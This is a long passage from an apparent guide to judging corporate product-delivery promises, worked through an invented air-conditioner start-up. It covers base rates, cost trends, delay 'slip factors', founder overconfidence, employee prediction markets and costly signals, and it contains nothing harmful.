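Karnofsky (2022) takes a more favorable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*. To find out whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved any attention, he commissioned the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their science fiction, and Arb scored only their non-fiction, so Karnofsky had not picked them for being right. Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction. Asimov's successes impressed Karnofsky, while Heinlein's included the safe prediction that there would be no time travel.

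Much of this dispute is about how to count near misses. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky's headline rates leave out the middle group. The programmer counted near misses as misses and declined to mark statements that were too vague. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 35 are clearly right, 35 are clearly wrong and 30 are in between. The success rate is 50% if the marker drops the middle group, 35% if they count it as wrong and 65% if they count it as right.

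Even the method of combining several people's marks can change the result. In a 2020 project, volunteers marked 105 predictions Kurzweil had made for 2019. Of all their marks, 12% were "true". But if the marks are first averaged for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions come out nearest to "true", because the volunteers often disagreed.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Arb had also graded ten of these predictions, and the models gave seven of them the same grade. The sample is tiny, but the three disagreements suggest that a success rate can depend a good deal on who grades the predictions.

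Generous grading made sense for Karnofsky's question, because someone who predicts video calls but gets the date wrong by five years has still understood something about the future, and an investor with a long horizon might profit from it. But a near miss doesn't help a customer waiting for an air conditioner. The best base rate for a dated promise comes from a track record that outsiders graded as strictly as the forecaster's own resolution criteria require.

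### Extending a measured trend

When a claim depends on a cost that people have measured for years, a forecaster can do better than counting past hits and misses. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the cost histories of 53 technologies. They forecast later costs using only the data up to a past date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

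Their basic model works with the natural logarithm of the cost, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, so a cost that falls 10% a year has a drift of about −0.105. The shock is random, with a typical size (standard deviation) of K. The forecast of log cost T years ahead is today's log cost plus T years of drift.

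The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for every later year, and over T years they contribute a variance of K²T. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited history. With m past yearly changes, that estimate has a variance of K²/m, and since the same mistake repeats every year, it contributes K²T²/m. In total:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (T + T²/m)

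Costs have runs of good and bad years, which make forecast errors larger, so Farmer and Lafond extended the model to allow for them. They then found that the errors for many technologies, at many forecast horizons, fitted one common distribution. A trend forecast therefore has a tested margin of error, which an expert's opinion usually lacks. For decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

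Cost trends vary widely among energy technologies. In 2013 dollars, solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal has risen and fallen over 150 years with no lasting trend. Electricity from nuclear plants has become two or three times as expensive. A forecaster who assumed any new energy technology would get cheaper the way solar did would have been badly wrong about nuclear power, which emerged at about the same time.

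Suppose Larkfield's alloy turns out to be one that several suppliers sell, and its price has fallen 10% a year for 16 years, with a K of 0.15. Suppose too that Larkfield can match the price of a conventional air conditioner only if the alloy's price halves in the two years before the deadline. Halving the price would lower its natural logarithm by 0.69, but two years of the trend would lower it by only 0.21. The standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √(2 + 4/16), or 0.225, so the price would have to beat the trend by more than two standard deviations. The basic model puts the chance of that at about 2%. If the deadline were five years away, the chance of halving would be about 33%.

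In this case the trend should outweigh almost anything the founders say about their costs. They might know how to use half as much alloy, but they don't control its market price, and their confidence about that price adds very little. Trends are most useful when, as here, a claim depends on a cost that many firms share and the history is long enough to show how erratic that cost is.

Industry trends are much less useful for claims about one firm's own invention. Nobody has a 16-year record of how many squeezes Larkfield's secret alloy survives. A falling industry-wide price also doesn't show which company will get a product to market. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends alongside expert opinion.

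### Finding cases without the famous ones

Where there is no measured trend, the forecaster has to go back to counting similar cases, and memory is a poor source of them. People remember the companies that changed an industry and the ones that ended in court, but not the hundreds of others that missed a date, ran out of money and closed without anyone writing about it.

Suppose that 100 young companies promised new kinds of appliance by a certain date and 10 delivered. Of the 90 that failed, 60 have since closed and taken down their websites. A forecaster who searches the web today finds the other 40 companies, 10 of which delivered, and calculates a base rate of 25% instead of the true 10%. Someone who collects cases from books about business frauds will make the opposite mistake and calculate a rate close to zero.

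The remedy is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as a ten-year-old trade fair catalogue, and to follow up every company on it. If a company has left no trace, counting it as a failure is usually safer than dropping it.

The published studies have a related gap because they start with predictions and measure how many came true. Kott and Perconti point out that their method misses technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted. The compressor manufacturer from the first section, who is worried about a surprise, would also need to know about those.

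### Choosing and blending the classes

A sensible person might choose any of these three classes for Larkfield. The first two are real, and the third is an invented example of what a forecaster might find in an old trade-fair catalogue.

| Reference class | Share that succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts of up to ten years (Fye and colleagues) | 38% | The event happened close to the predicted year |
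| Forecasts of physical military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 65% | Anyone had a working system after 20 years or more |
| Appliances using a new physical principle, promised by young companies (invented) | 1 of 12, or 8% | The company sold it on time, at the promised price and performance |

Averaging the three classes, which gives 37%, would be a mistake because they measure different events and only the third matches Larkfield's promise. The military figure concerns whether anyone eventually gets the technology to work. It could help with a question such as "Will any company sell a room air conditioner of this kind by 2048?", but it does not belong in a forecast for 2028.

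The 38% covers technologies that arrived roughly when predicted, from any maker and at any price. To apply it to one company's plan, the forecaster has to estimate how often such a technology also comes from the company that promised it, at the promised price and performance, and multiply the 38% by that fraction. If the fraction is one in three, the starting probability is 0.38 ÷ 3, or about 13%. The one in three is a guess, and the forecaster should record it as one.

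That leaves a broad class at 13%, with many cases but a loose fit, and a close class at 8%, with a good fit but only 12 cases. One more success in the close class would have doubled its rate. A reasonable way to combine them is to treat the broad class as if it were a few extra close cases:

starting probability = (s + k × b) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of close cases, s is the number that succeeded, b is the converted rate from the broad class, and k is the weight given to the broad class, measured in close cases. If the forecaster sets k at 6, the result is (1 + 6 × 0.13) ÷ 18, or about 10%. b has a large effect when there are few close cases, and the effect shrinks as the forecaster finds more.

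The choice of k makes little difference in this example. Setting it at 3 gives 9%, and setting it at 12 gives about 11%. The conversion matters much more. Without it, putting the raw 38% into the formula with k at 6 would have given Larkfield a starting probability of 18%.

The starting probability also depends on how accurate the records in the close class are. If one of the 11 supposed failures turns out to have delivered on time, perhaps under a new company name, the starting probability rises from 10% to about 15%. Spending an afternoon checking what happened to those 11 companies would probably improve the forecast more than any refinement of the formula.

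## Correcting the announced date for the usual delay

Larkfield Cooling has promised to put its air conditioner on sale by 31 December 2028. Companies often miss dates like this, almost always by being late, so a forecaster can correct the date before learning anything about the alloy. The correction is a slip factor, the actual time to delivery divided by the time promised. If a company promises a product in 10 months and delivers it in 15, its slip factor is 1.5.

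### How late announced products arrive

A preannouncement is a public statement about a product made well before the product is available. In *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan took the position of an outsider deciding whether to believe one. They asked 1,252 managers, mostly heads of marketing, at computer hardware, software and telecommunications businesses about the latest product each had preannounced in the previous two years. Of the 113 products for which they received usable answers, 80 (71%) were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks and at most by a year.

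Software delays may be worse. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), cited by Wu and colleagues, studied 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 and found that 47% were more than three months late.

These averages are in weeks, so to turn them into slip factors we need to know how far ahead the companies announced their dates. A nine-week delay gives a slip factor of about 1.36 on a six-month promise but only 1.09 on a two-year promise like Larkfield's.

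Wu and colleagues also found that delays were longer for more innovative products and for products announced to answer or pre-empt a competitor. Delays were shorter at companies whose departments worked well together and whose top managers cared about punctuality. Dominant companies, and companies whose partners could punish them for lateness, also tended to be more punctual, though the evidence for both was weaker.

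In the survey, new products that would replace one of the company's own were later than others. Wu and colleagues had expected companies to hurry with these products, because customers stop buying the old model while they wait. Osborne Computer, for example, announced its next machine too early, lost its sales and filed for bankruptcy. The researchers suggest that as the announced date approaches, managers grow reluctant to replace a product that still sells well.

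An outsider can judge some of these factors, such as innovativeness, but cannot easily see how well departments cooperate, which was the factor most strongly linked to delay. That link is also open to doubt, because the managers rated their companies after they knew whether the product had been late, and a delay may have made them remember more quarrels.

### Why unproven technology is likely to be later

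A correction of nine weeks would be far too small for Larkfield. Wu and colleagues surveyed only business units with at least 250 employees, in industries that constantly release new models, and many of those products were presumably improvements on something the company already knew how to make. They also asked how many weeks late each product had been, which a manager could not answer for a product that had not yet been released. The late products in the software sample eventually reached customers too, so an average delay from either sample leaves out products that companies abandoned.

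A 1995 Standish Group survey of 8,000 American software projects, also cited by Wu and colleagues, found that more than 30% were cancelled.

Crowdfunding offers another count of products that never arrive, because backers pay in advance and know what the company owes them. Mollick, in *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, surveyed 47,188 backers and estimated that about 9% of funded projects failed to deliver, with a possible range of 5 to 14%. Adweek reported that 65% of backers agreed that their reward came on time. But many Kickstarter projects are books, albums and board games, which need no new technology, so the failure rate for machines like Larkfield's is probably at least 9%.

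Some companies join the stock market by merging with a blank-cheque company, a listed shell that has raised money to buy a business it has not yet chosen. They often publish revenue projections for several years ahead, and a forecaster can treat each projection as a dated promise. When the electric-car maker Lucid announced such a merger in February 2021, it projected revenue of about $2.2 billion for 2022. Its actual revenue was about $0.6 billion that year and $0.8 billion in 2024. Lucid had given itself 22 months to reach $2.2 billion a year and had not reached it after 46 months, so its slip factor was at least 2.1. This is weak evidence about other companies, because Lucid is a single example chosen for its easily found numbers. To get a class average, the forecaster would have to repeat the calculation for every company that merged this way in a given year.

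Revenue also shows when a product has launched but isn't selling well. Salesforce, a business software company, announced its Agentforce platform in 2024 with a goal of one billion AI agents by the end of 2025. TechTarget reports that only 6% of Salesforce's customers were on paid Agentforce plans by early 2026. The goal counts agents and the 6% counts customers, so they can't be compared directly, but a forecaster who recorded only the launch would have missed the weak demand.

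### Why companies announce too early

Vaporware is a product that a company announces but delivers very late or never. People often use the word to accuse a company of lying, but lying is hard to prove because an honest company with a difficult project can leave the same public record.

A company can gain from a false announcement because competitors may not develop a similar product if they think one is coming, and customers may wait for it instead of buying from someone else. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2019), in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*, note that companies are thought to have a stronger incentive to announce early when a product becomes more useful as more people own it. In such markets, making customers wait also stops a rival from building up a base of users.

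Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled how false announcements affect competitors. They assumed that a false announcement harms the company that makes it, but did not explain how. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, explain the harm as a loss of reputation.

In a model by Choi and colleagues, a company launches two products, one after the other. Before each launch, customers can buy an existing product or wait for the new one. The company knows whether its new product is good, always wants customters to wait, and can tell them whatever it likes. By the second product it has no future sales to protect, so customers ignore its announcement as cheap talk, meaning a statement the company can make without penalty even if it is false. Lying about the first product is riskier, because customers discover the lie at launch and become less willing to wait for the second. Able companies have the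 most to lose, since they will probably have a good second product to sell. If future sales matter enough, companies in the model that are above a certain level of ability tell the truth, and the others always claim that their product is good.

As an invented example, suppose companies' chances of making a good product are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and those above 50% are honest. Every company with a good product announces that it is good, and 75% of companies with a poor product claim the same. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33, which raises the chance of a good product from 50% to 57%. After the launch, customers would see a 22% chance of a good second product from a company that had lied, compared with 67% from a company that had admitted its first was poor.

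A company has less reason to protect its reputation if it may not survive to sell a second product. Larkfield has to raise money next spring and may have no later customers if it fails. A large listed company has more to lose. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Hendricks and Singhal in which 101 companies that missed launch dates lost an average of 5.25% of their market value when they announced the delay.

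*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (2013) models an established company that does not know how big the market for a new product will be. Announcing the product might scare off a competitor, but it can also suggest that the market is worth entering. When early publicity would do little to increase demand, a company that is bad at forecasting the market announces plans it may not intend to carry out ("vaporware"). A company that is good at forecasting keeps quiet, even if it is going ahead, so that its rivals stay pessimistic ("suddenware"). When publicity would increase demand a lot, a company that is good at forecasting announces its plans truthfully. The model is about whether a company means to develop the product, and a sincere company can still be very late.

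### Why honest people are late too

The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy,"* Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses to predict when they would submit them. The students had no investors to impress, but they still underestimated the time they needed. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, and they took an average of 55.5, a slip factor of about 1.6. Only 30% finished by the date they had given. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

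The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. If two semesters is about 240 days, the average for all 37 students was at least 75 days.

The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A forecaster should therefore move an announced date later rather than ignore it.

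In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for doing the work, 3% about problems that might come up and 1% about past problems. When the researchers asked about past delays, the students remembered them but tended to blame temporary, one-off causes.

Recalling past delays did not by itself make predictions much more accurate. Students given a one-hour computer assignment and no special instructions predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days on average, and took 6.8. Those who first recalled how late they usually finished predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also had to describe how the new assignment could end up finishing at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, but the averages matched only because some students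 now overestimated their time, offsetting those who underestimated it. Individual predictions were still wrong by about two days, as in the other groups.

Outsiders can overcorrect for delay. Students who had information about others doing an assignment predicted that the others would take 8.5 days on average, but the actual average was 6.8. A forecaster therefore needs a measured estimate of how much projects usually slip, not just a general suspicion of deadlines. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how this estimate can come from a reference class of similar past projects.

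The students met deadlines set by someone else more often than they finished by the dates they had predicted themselves. In one of the experiments, 81% of students with an external deadline met it, but only 39% finished by their predicted date. If Larkfield had signed a contract with a retailer with a large penalty for late delivery, its announced date would need a smaller correction.

### Measuring one founder's slip factor

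Some founders have made enough promises to have a slip factor of their own. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, has been giving dates for self-driving cars since at least 2015. Here are three of them, with the time that had passed by the end of 2024:

| Promise | Time promised | Time passed by end of 2024 | Slip factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | 24 months | 108 months | At least 4.5 |
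| October 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | 14 months | 98 months | At least 7.0 |
| April 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | 20 months | 68 months | At least 3.4 |

In January 2025, Elon Musk promised that Tesla would open a paid driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June. Tesla opened one on 22 June for a limited group of customers, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. If that launch counts, the service opened on time and the slip factor is about 1. But Musk had used the word "unsupervised", and Tesla missed the date if that word rules out the employee.

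If a forecaster counts the Austin service as a kept promise and averages only the promises Musk has kept, the slip factor is 1, even though Musk is well known for missing dates. Leaving out unfulfilled promises is a serious mistake because the longest delays are the most likely to be unfinished. The forecaster should record an unfulfilled promise as a delay that is still growing, with a slip factor of "at least 4.5", for example.

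A rough way to include promises that are still open is to add up all the waiting time, in multiples of the time promised, and divide by the number of promises kept. Suppose a founder has delivered two products, at 1.5 and 2.5 times the promised time, and two more are still unfinished at 2 and 4 times. The finished products average 2, but adding all four waits and dividing by the two deliveries gives 10/2 = 5. This assumes that every project will finish eventually, and that a late project is as likely to finish in the next month as in any earlier month. Either assumption may be wrong, but leaving out the open promises usually gives a worse estimate.

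All three promises in the table depended on Tesla solving much the same technical problem, so they are closer to one long delay than to three independent ones. The Austin promise also differed in that Musk made it five months ahead, when Tesla would have known a lot about what it could launch. A founder's record on promises made months ahead may be little help in judging promises made years ahead.

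### Combining the founder's record with the class average

Most founders have made only a few dated promises, so luck has a large effect on their average delay. The remedy, as with a small reference class, is to blend the founder's average with the broader average for similar companies.

Slip factors multiply, so averaging them works best with logarithms, as it does for cost trends. Logarithms also limit the effect of one very late project. For slip factors of 1, 1 and 7, the ordinary average is 3, while the average calculated through logarithms is 1.9.

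Suppose similar companies have an average slip factor of 1.5, and the founders' own averages have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 in natural logarithms. That puts about two-thirds of founders between 0.9 and 2.5. Larkfield's founder, let us say, has completed three earlier projects with slip factors of 2, 3 and 4.5, which average 3 on the log scale. One founder's projects typically vary with a spread of 0.6. The weight on the founder's own record is:

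weight = (n ÷ s²) ÷ (n ÷ s² + 1 ÷ c²)

Here n is the number of projects, s is the spread between one founder's projects, and c is the spread between founders. The weight is 8.33 ÷ (8.33 + 4), or 0.68, and the estimate is:

log of slip factor = 0.68 × ln 3 + 0.32 × ln 1.5 = 0.877

That is a slip factor of about 2.4. With only one earlier project, with a slip factor of 3, the weight would have been 0.41 and the estimate 2.0.

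The estimate depends on whether Musk's promises are independent. The three slip factors in the table average at least 4.7. Counting them as three projects gives an estimate of about 3.3, and counting them as one gives about 2.4. Both estimates are too low because all three delays were still growing at the end of 2024.

### Turning the slip factor into a range of dates

If Larkfield made its promise at the end of 2026, it gave itself 24 months. Multiplying by the slip factor of 2.4 gives about 58 months, or October 2031. That date is the middle of a wide range, because the founder's true average is uncertain (a spread of about 0.28) and individual projects vary around it (0.6). The combined spread is √(0.28² + 0.6²), or about 0.66. If the logarithms of the slip factors follow a bell curve, Larkfield has about a 9% chance of finishing on time, meaning a slip factor of 1 or less.

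That 9% applies only if Larkfield delivers at all. The earlier starting probability of 10% was for selling the product on time, so it already included the risk of lateness, and applying the slip factor to it would count that risk twice. The forecaster first has to work out the chance that the product ever arrives. For a founder with no record, the class average of 1.5 and a combined spread of 0.78 give a 30% chance of being on time if the product arrives. A 10% chance of on-time delivery therefore implies that the chance of the product ever arriving is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one in three.

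Assuming the founder's record affects only the timing, the forecasts are:

| Product on sale by the end of | Founder with no record | Founder with three late projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 3% |
| 2029 | 17% | 8% |
| 2030 | 21% | 13% |
| 2032 | 27% | 21% |
| 2036 | 31% | 29% |
| Never | 67% | 67% |

The founder's record matters a great deal to a customer who needs an air conditioner in 2028, but hardly at all to a compressor manufacturer worried about 2036.

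The forecast should also change as time passes without a product. If Larkfield has sold nothing by the end of 2030, the chance that it never sells anything rises from 67% to 85% for the founder with no record, but only to 77% for the one who is usually late. A long delay is weaker evidence of failure when the founder's successful projects were also very late.

Larkfield will probably announce a new date before then. The forecaster should keep measuring the delay from the original promise, because otherwise a company that is always a year from launch will never look more than a year late. The wording of the new date can also help. Ku, Huang and Kuo (2011), in *Signaling new product introduction delays*, surveyed 113 Taiwanese manufacturers and found that the longer a company expected a delay to last, the less clearly it announced the new date. The correlation was modest (−0.38), and companies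 were also vaguer when they expected competitors to react strongly. Even so, the forecaster should expect a longer delay after "later in 2029" than after "15 March 2029".

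## Judging what the confidence of founders and employees is worth

Larkfield's founder puts the chance of selling air conditioners by the end of 2028 at 90%, while the record of similar companies suggests 10%. A forecaster should give the founder's estimate some weight, because the founder has watched hundreds of hours of tests that Larkfield has never published, but should not simply adopt it.

Part of the founder's confidence may come from private knowledge, such as an unpublished test in which the alloy survived a simulated summer, and only that part should raise anyone's forecast. Part may be sincere bias, if the founder sees an ambiguous result as a good one. The rest may be strategy, if the founder privately puts the odds at 60% but says 90% because Larkfield has to raise money in the spring.

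An outsider can't break down one person's estimate this way. Researchers have come closer with groups of insiders, by asking for their odds when no investors were listening and by letting them bet.

### Why honest founders are too optimistic

Suppose 1,000 engineers each consider starting a company, and every company would have a 20% chance of success. The engineers don't know that, so they guess. Their guesses are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%, with 200 engineers making each guess. The average guess is 20%, which is correct. But only people who see a chance of at least 30% will give up a salary to try, so 400 companies start, and their founders' average guess is 32.5%. The founders are too optimistic, even though nobody lied, because the engineers with lower guesses kept their jobs.

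Real ventures also differ in quality, so some high guesses come from people with better ideas. If differences in quality accounted for half the variation in the guesses, the 400 companies would have about a 26% chance on average, which is higher than the 20% for the whole thousand but still lower than the founders believe.

Economists have called this the "entrepreneur's curse", a phrase that *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) credits to De Meza and Southey. It also applies to staff, since engineers who expect Larkfield to fail don't apply for jobs there. Employees' enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that the founder is right.

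A similar filter applies to investors. Suppose a hopeless company pitches to 40 investors, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The company will announce any investment it gets but not the refusals.

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 members of an American small-business federation who had started or bought a business, typically about a year earlier. The owners rated their business's odds of success on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10. The average rating was 8.1, and a third of the owners chose 10.

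Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. The comparison is rough because the survey did not define success, and a business that changed hands may have been sold at a profit. Nearly half the businesses were shops, and high-technology firms seem to survive more often.

The owners also rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, which is harder to excuse. When Cooper and colleagues asked about the odds of "any business like yours", the average fell to 5.9. About 68% of owners thought their own chances were better, and 5% thought they were worse. Most of this confidence was probably sincere, since the owners were filling in a survey and not asking a bank for a loan.

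Cooper and colleagues also checked whether the best-prepared owners were the most confident, by comparing the owners' stated odds with nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, starting capital, number of partners and experience of a similar business. Together these factors explained about 1% of the variation in the odds, and badly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones. The analysis didn't cover which businesses survived, so owners may have known something useful that the nine factors missed. But their confidence didn't reflect the advantages that an outsider could check.

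Selection may not be the only cause. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people talk up an option once they have chosen it, and they surveyed owners only after the owners had committed themselves. An outsider hears from founders at the same stage, so the correction applies either way. Based on the survey, an outsider could ask the founder how often companies like Larkfield succeed. The answer will probably still be too high, but it should be closer to the truth than the founder's figure for Larkfield.

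### What employees forecast when they could bet

A survey can measure optimism, but unlike a prediction market, it gives people no reason to think hard or to admit what they know. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays 1 is trading at 0.46, the market's forecast is roughly a 46% chance.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studies prediction markets that Google, Ford and "Firm X", an anonymous basic-materials conglomerate, ran for their employees. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies Firm X as Koch Industries and describes how each market worked.

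Google opened its markets to all its employees, and 1,463 people placed at least one trade between 2005 and 2007. Employees received play money each quarter and traded on questions such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a project would finish on time. At the end of each quarter, Google converted the play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Ford limited trading to staff with relevant expertise, who traded on weekly sales of six vehicle lines and on whether focus groups would like proposed features. Firm X invited 58 employees to forecast outside events such as commodity prices and elections, and 57 took part.

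The forecasts were decent even though conditions were poor for a market, with few traders, small prizes and plenty of people who had a stake in looking good. Prices at Google and Firm X were close to calibrated. At Ford, the market's squared errors on sales were 25% lower than those of the company's official forecaster, although a gap that large could have arisen by luck (p = 0.104). The markets at Google and Firm X also beat the experts who had set the questions and tried to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that these experts may have put less work into the task than Ford's forecaster put into his forecasts.

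Together, insiders can know more than the person whose job is to make the forecast, but they can also be too hopeful about their own company. Cowgill and colleagues found that Google's early prediction markets overpriced outcomes good for Google by about 10 percentage points. The error was largest on questions with only two possible answers, where the good outcome traded at an average of 46%. Buyers lost an average of 26 points, which means the good outcome happened only about 20% of the time.

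Many of those two-answer questions were about quarterly goals, and Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time. Traders who paid 46% had apparently noticed that colleagues were falling short, but hadn't noticed by how much.

The optimism was almost entirely about whether projects would finish on schedule. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no significant optimism about product quality or demand, and Firm X's traders, who bet only on events beyond the company's control, showed hardly any bias. This is a problem for anyone relying on Larkfield's staff to predict its launch date, because Google's employees got that kind of question wrong.

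People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to be optimistic. The 2013 draft's introduction reports that they neither gained nor lost systematically, but its results section reports lower returns. New employees were also optimistic, especially about deadlines and demand. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters, who understood the work but mostly had no project of their own to defend, were less optimistic and made more profitable trades.

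Google seems to have had every source of confidence that might lie behind the founder's 90%. Market prices appeared on the company's internal home page, so a team could have bet on itself to impress its managers. Some of the optimism clearly came from mood, because when Google's share price rose 2%, good outcomes traded 3 to 4 points higher, and the effect faded within two days. The new employees may not have learned yet that Google's deadlines were targets. The bias had disappeared by the end of the period studied, as experienced traders bet against it and unskilled ones gave up.

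When a founder makes a prediction in an interview, nobody bets against it, and the founder loses nothing in 2026 if it proves wrong in 2028. If people risking prizes and their reputation among colleagues still put the probability at 46% when it was 20%, a founder's public estimate deserves much less trust than theirs.

Knowledge inside a company may also fail to reach the people who make its announcements. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second internal market in 2020, recalls in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT surprised Google's management much more than it did the employees close to Google's own language models. Schwarz had earlier worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page challenged it to provide 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year, but in 2020 it was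 providing 50 to 200. Schwarz wondered whether a company-wide bet would have warned the executives in time. One Waymo vice-president admired a prototype market but explained that the division's goal was to restrict that kind of information.

If a forecaster can talk to only one person at Larkfield, an experienced engineer who works next door to the alloy team may be a better choice than the founder.

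### How little "we are confident" is worth

Founders and employees usually face no penalty if their public confidence proves wrong, so it is weak evidence that the company will deliver. Suppose 97% of companies that will deliver say they are confident, and so do 95% of companies that won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.95, or 1.02, which raises a 10% forecast of delivery to 10.2%. Ten interviews with a founder are no more evidence than one, since the founder is repeating the same belief.

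Nearly all companies express confidence in their plans, so hearing it tells a forecaster almost nothing, but a company's refusal to express it can matter. On the same numbers, 3% of companies that will deliver decline to express confidence, compared with 5% of companies that won't deliver. That ratio of 0.6 would lower the forecast from 10% to about 6%.

The remedy is to look for a costly signal, meaning an act or statement that would be much more expensive for a company whose claim is false. Suppose a chain of shops offers to stock Larkfield's air conditioner on the condition that Larkfield pays $3 million if it misses the date. The contract would be worth $1 million to Larkfield because it would make fundraising easier. If the founders believe the probability of delivering on time is p, the expected penalty is (1 − p) × $3 million. Signing is worthwhile only if that is less than $1 million,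 which requires p to be above two-thirds. Founders who privately put the probability at 30% will therefore refuse to sign, even if they sound confident in interviews.

The contract filters out deliberate exaggeration but not sincere bias. A founder who believes the chance of success is 80% will sign even if the true chance is 20%, expecting a penalty of $600,000 when the real expected penalty is $2.4 million.

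A penalty clause also fails as evidence of confidence if Larkfield can't pay the penalty. If the company would have only $500,000 left after missing its date, it can't lose more than that, and the $1 million advantage makes signing worthwhile however unlikely it is to meet the date. Start-ups are often in this position. Before giving a penalty clause much weight, the forecaster should check whether the company could still pay after missing its date.

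### Acts that reveal what insiders believe

Here is a rough ranking of acts outsiders can often observe. The likelihood ratios are judgements about a typical young company, not measurements. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them.

| Act, strongest first | Ratio | Why it carries information | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract with a large penalty for missing the date or specification | 3 | A company that expects to be late expects to pay | The company may be unable to pay, or may have a clause that lets it move the date |
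| Building a factory that can make only this product | 2 | Most of the money is lost if the product fails | A government or lender may be paying, and a bare building can be sold |
| Several senior engineers leaving in the year before launch | 0.5 | They have seen the tests and may be giving up valuable shares | A rival may have offered more, or their shares may already be secure |
| Founders investing their own savings | 1.5 | They lose personally if they are wrong | It proves sincerity, which many failed founders also had |
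| Obtaining permits | 1.3 | Applications take work, and an official examines them | The official may check safety but not performance, cost or demand |
| Founders selling shares | 0.8 | The people who know most prefer cash | They may need to pay tax, buy a house or spread their risk |

Founders' confidence deserves little extra weight because they have invested their own money. Half of the owners Cooper and colleagues surveyed had put at least $20,000 into their businesses, in 1980s dollars, and the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more. They had good reason to assess their chances carefully, yet a third of them saw no possibility of failure.

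Outside investment is even easier to misread. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a share of Larkfield that will be worth $300 million if the air conditioner succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. The investment breaks even on average if the chance of success is 3.3%, and an investor who believes the chance is 5% expects to get back $15 million on average. Larkfield can therefore truthfully say "A leading fund has backed us" when the fund's own forecast is half the 10% that the forecaster started with. A bank loan at an ordinary interest rate would be better evidence, since a lender gains nothing extra from a spectacular success and has to care about the chance of failure.

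A factory is evidence of confidence in a plan only to the extent that the factory has no other use. If Larkfield leases an ordinary warehouse, it has committed to very little. Machines built to shape its secret alloy are stronger evidence, particularly if Larkfield has already paid for them. Permits can also be weak evidence, because a company can get permission to build a plant years before it knows what the plant will make. If the launch is 18 months away and a permit takes two years, failing to apply for it would be much more revealing than obtaining one.

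A single departure is hard to interpret because people leave jobs for many reasons, and agreements with the company may prevent them from giving the real one. Several departures close together matter more, especially if the people leaving ran the tests and would have earned a lot by staying until launch. With share sales, consider the size and timing. A founder who sells 5% of a holding after eight years probably wants the money for personal reasons, such as buying a house, but selling most of it a month before an important test suggests that the founder expects a bad result.

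Anthropic's share offering shows how mixed these signals can be. The company filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that existing shareholders will sell some of their shares alongside the company. That alone is very weak evidence of doubt, because early investors and employees in almost any successful start-up eventually want some cash. The founders will also hold a special share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. This is not a sign of faith in the company, because the share has no economic rights and so gives the founders control without putting any of their money at risk.

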